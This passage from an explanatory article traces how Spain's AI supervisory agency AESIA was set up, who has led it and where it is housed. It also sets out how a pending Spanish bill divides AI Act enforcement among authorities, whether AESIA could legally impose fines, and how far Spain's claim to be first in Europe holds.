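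In December 2023 the government named the members of AESIA's Governing Council, and esmartcity.es published the list. AESIA would begin operating with the council's first meeting. Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, was to chair it. Three of the ministry's four seats went to its own officials, including Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, who had answered AlgorithmWatch's questions about the budget. The fourth went to the head of IT at the social security administration, which belongs to another ministry. The outside expert was Nuria Oliver, who runs an AI research foundation in Alicante, one of the cities that lost the bid to host the agency.

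The agency had no director until 12 June 2024, when the council appointed Ignacio (Ignasi) Belda, according to the BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024). By then Mayte Ledo had replaced Artigas as secretary of state, and therefore as president of AESIA. By February 2025 María González Veracruz held both posts, making her the agency's third president in about fourteen months.

Six days after Belda's appointment, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública expected to start selecting the other staff within weeks. The first employees worked from home. In February 2025 the staff moved into the first floor of the Casa de Veeduría, in A Coruña's old town. On 14 February the council met in person in A Coruña for the first time, and AESIA (2025) announced that on-site work had begun.

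Legally, AESIA began work when its council first met, around the end of 2023. But a council can't supervise anything without a director or employees, so the second half of 2024 is a better date for when work began in practice.

### La Terraza and the staff

AESIA's use of the Casa de Veeduría was temporary. Under the agreement of 18 June 2024, the city lent the state La Terraza, a building in the central Méndez Núñez gardens, free of charge for four years. The city would pay for the building works, and AESIA for the fitting-out and utilities. A Coruña thus took on part of the set-up costs, although its bid had made no commitment on them.

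AESIA had probably moved into La Terraza by September 2026. *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (Código Cero, 2026), a report in a Galician technology magazine, names the building as the agency's seat and describes working sessions at the headquarters with Polish and Lithuanian officials. The city opened the Casa de Veeduría as a multi-purpose venue the same month, according to *La nueva casa de Veeduría abre sus puertas* (García, 2026) in La Voz de Galicia. If the four-year rent-free period began when the agreement was signed, more than half of it had already passed.

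There is less evidence on staffing. The government first planned for about 40 state officials. In June 2024 it widened the plan to include contract staff as well as civil servants. The slides in La Moncloa's *AESIA*, from the prime minister's office, refer to selecting both quickly enough to reach a "masa crítica" (critical mass). AESIA did not give a headcount when it announced the start of on-site work, so it is unclear how close it had come to 40.

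Belda is no longer the director. Alberto Gago held the post in September 2026, when he met the rector of the University of A Coruña to discuss joint projects. In Universidade da Coruña's *A UDC e a AESIA preparan proxectos comúns* (2026), Gago credited the university's support with helping to bring the agency to the city. Some of the university's researchers also sit on AESIA's "ideas laboratory", a group that studies trends in AI. Gago's tribute was a courtesy, but it is a little odd because research was Granada's strongest point in the 2022 assessments.

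### What the final AI Act required

The government had designed AESIA with the single "national supervisory authority" of the 2021 proposal in mind. The EU dropped that model. Under the final AI Act, each member state has to designate at least two kinds of authority, whose names come from EU product safety law:

- A **market surveillance authority** checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.
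- A **notifying authority** approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems before they reach the market.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities under the EU's AI Act. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build many other products.

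In an August dossier on the Spanish AI bill, the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) explained that the authorities must exercise their powers independently and that governments must give them enough money, staff and equipment. Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate.

The final AI Act still let countries rely on existing regulators, and it gave Spain no particular reason to put all supervision in one agency. AESIA could be useful for coordination and for supervising systems that no other regulator covered.

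In the June 2024 slides, La Moncloa already described AESIA as Spain's market surveillance authority and single point of contact. At that time, the EU had not yet published the AI Act in its Official Journal, and no Spanish law had designated AESIA for either role.

### How Spain plans to divide supervision

The designations are in a bill that has moved slowly. The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced that the bill would follow the urgent procedure. The cabinet did not send it to Congress until 26 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU's deadline. The bill was before the economy committee that summer and had not passed when the August dossier appeared. Because it is an organic law, it needs an absolute majority in Congress, which the governing parties do not have on their own.

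Article 5 of the bill, which parliament published as the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), divides market surveillance as follows:

| Authority | Main areas under the bill |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Banned manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or school; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; transparency duties |
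| Data protection agency and its regional counterparts | Banned scraping of facial images and banned biometric categorisation; most other biometric identification; migration, asylum and borders |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Banned crime prediction and banned live facial recognition by police; other law enforcement systems; courts |
| Banco de España and the securities regulator (CNMV) | Credit scoring by the firms they supervise |
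| Insurance and pension funds directorate | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

The Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence would be the notifying authority for most high-risk systems outside the regulated product sectors. It belongs to the Secretariat of State whose head presides over AESIA.

AESIA would also have several tasks that cut across this division. It would receive complaints from the public and pass them on, run the national test environment for AI systems, and publish penalties. If a product regulator reported that it lacked the means to supervise AI, AESIA would do so until the regulator was ready. It would be the authority for any practice the EU bans in future, unless the cabinet chose another.

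The bill would give AESIA less authority than the term "árbitro" (referee) suggests, which La Moncloa (2026) used for the agency in its slides on the bill. Under article 5, any authority, including AESIA, must request a report from another authority before making a decision that may affect the other's responsibilities. In serious incidents, AESIA could propose or coordinate measures, but each authority would keep its own powers.

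In the bill's preamble, the government also explained that the AI Act requires supervisors with a special independent status for law enforcement, borders, justice and democracy. It gave this as its reason for choosing the data protection agency and the judiciary council for some of these fields, which implies that AESIA, in its current form, would not qualify. The judiciary council would probably supervise police tools such as Veripol and Viogen, so AESIA would have fewer cases against other state bodies.

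Yet the government would have AESIA supervise the high-risk systems used in elections and other democratic processes, which belong to the same sensitive group. The second additional provision offers a possible solution, since it allows six months to turn AESIA into one of the public-law entities listed in article 84 of Law 40/2015. That list includes independent administrative authorities, but the preamble does not specify which form AESIA should take. If the government made it an independent authority, AESIA would have the status that parliament decided not to give it in 2022.

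### Could AESIA impose fines from August 2025?

In September 2026, El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reported that AESIA had held full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to 35 million euros. The date and amount correspond to the EU AI Act's chapter on penalties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025 and sets the maximum fine for banned practices at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

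A respectable legal argument supports El Plural's version. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and this one describes the main offences and sets the upper limits on fines. Parliament had already given AESIA, in the start-ups law, any powers of inspection and sanction that European rules might assign to it. On this reading, the regulation and the start-ups law were enough together.

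The AI Act leaves each member state to designate its authorities and set its own rules on penalties. Spain had done neither by law, so there was no power to penalise for the start-ups law to pass on to AESIA. Article 25 of the Spanish constitution also requires the law to define an offence before anyone can be penalised for it, and Law 40/2015 requires a legal provision that expressly gives an authority the power to penalise.

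The government agrees, writing in the bill's preamble that only a text with the rank of law can define infringements, grade the penalties and assign the power to impose them. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), the press release that announced the bill, includes the same point. The bill would supply the missing rules, with three classes of infringement, limitation periods and a procedure. The lightest penalties would have a maximum of 500,000 euros or 0.5% of turnover. Public bodies would receive warnings and orders to correct the problem instead of fines.

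El Plural's statement is therefore wrong, or at least premature. It is correct only in that the European rules on fines had started to apply in August 2025. As of August 2026, AESIA could advise companies, publish guidance, train people and run voluntary schemes, but it had no secure legal basis for fining anyone under the AI Act.

Companies still had to follow the regulation, whose bans have applied since February 2025. Other Spanish authorities could act against an AI system that broke a different law. The data protection agency, for example, can impose fines when a system misuses personal data.

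### Four meanings of "first"

In September 2022, the government was still aiming to make Spain the first country in Europe with such an agency. After approving the statute in August 2023, it presented this as a fact. Later official wording was vaguer. La Moncloa in June 2024 and AESIA in February 2025 both used the phrase "pionera en Europa" (a pioneer in Europe), and AESIA added that other countries were already looking to it as a model. This wording is easier to defend because more than one country can be a pioneer.

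Two older bodies are the most serious rivals.

A 2018 law created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which, like AESIA, is a public body with its own legal personality. It began with voluntary certification of blockchain platforms and smart contracts, and Malta's 2019 AI strategy added a voluntary certification programme for AI. AI was only part of the authority's work. Voluntary certification is also arguably not supervision, though AESIA's own supervision was to be voluntary at first too.

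In January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The unit identifies risks that cut across sectors and helps Dutch regulators work together and interpret the rules consistently. It has no statute of its own, and the government did not give it new powers to impose penalties. But the authority it belongs to is independent of the government and can already issue fines under data protection law.

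| Meaning of "first" | Spain | Closest rivals | Was Spain first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided for in law | December 2021 | Malta, 2018 | Only if the body must be devoted to AI |
| Dedicated agency with its own statute | August 2023 | Malta, 2018, with a wider remit | Yes, on a strict reading of "dedicated" |
| In operation | Late 2023 in law, second half of 2024 in practice | Malta; Dutch unit, January 2023 | No, unless only dedicated agencies count |
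| Legal power to enforce the AI Act | Not by August 2026 | Denmark, August 2025; Germany, July 2026 | No |

Spain's date in the first row is a little early, since the budget law did not create the agency. The Dutch governing parties had agreed on an algorithm supervisor about two weeks before that law, in their coalition agreement of 15 December 2021, but the agreement had no legal force.

The second meaning suits AESIA best. Neither the Maltese authority nor the Dutch unit was a separate agency created specifically to supervise AI, and other countries have been slow to set one up. According to the Congreso de los Diputados, Ireland's government introduced a bill in June 2026 to establish an AI Office, almost three years after the Spanish decree. The Irish office would be an independent statutory body, a status AESIA lacks.

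On the third meaning, the Dutch unit was working seven months before AESIA had a statute and 17 months before it had a director. That unit was a coordination unit and arguably not a supervisor, but AESIA could not compel companies to do anything in 2024 either, and much of its work was also advice and coordination.

Spain's claim to be first is weakest on enforcement, which is probably what most readers would have in mind. Denmark passed a law in May 2025 that named its authorities and took effect on 2 August, the EU's deadline. Ireland designated its authorities in July 2025, though its rules on penalties were still before parliament a year later. Germany's law of 28 July 2026 covers both authorities and penalties. Spain was not alone in being late, since France and Italy had not finished adapting their national rules by August 2026, but creating an agency early had not given it a lead in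 enforcing the regulation.

AESIA's experience has still been of some use to other countries. Polish and Lithuanian officials visited in September 2026 to learn how Spain was applying the AI Act, as part of a project that the Commission had selected from more than 300 proposals.
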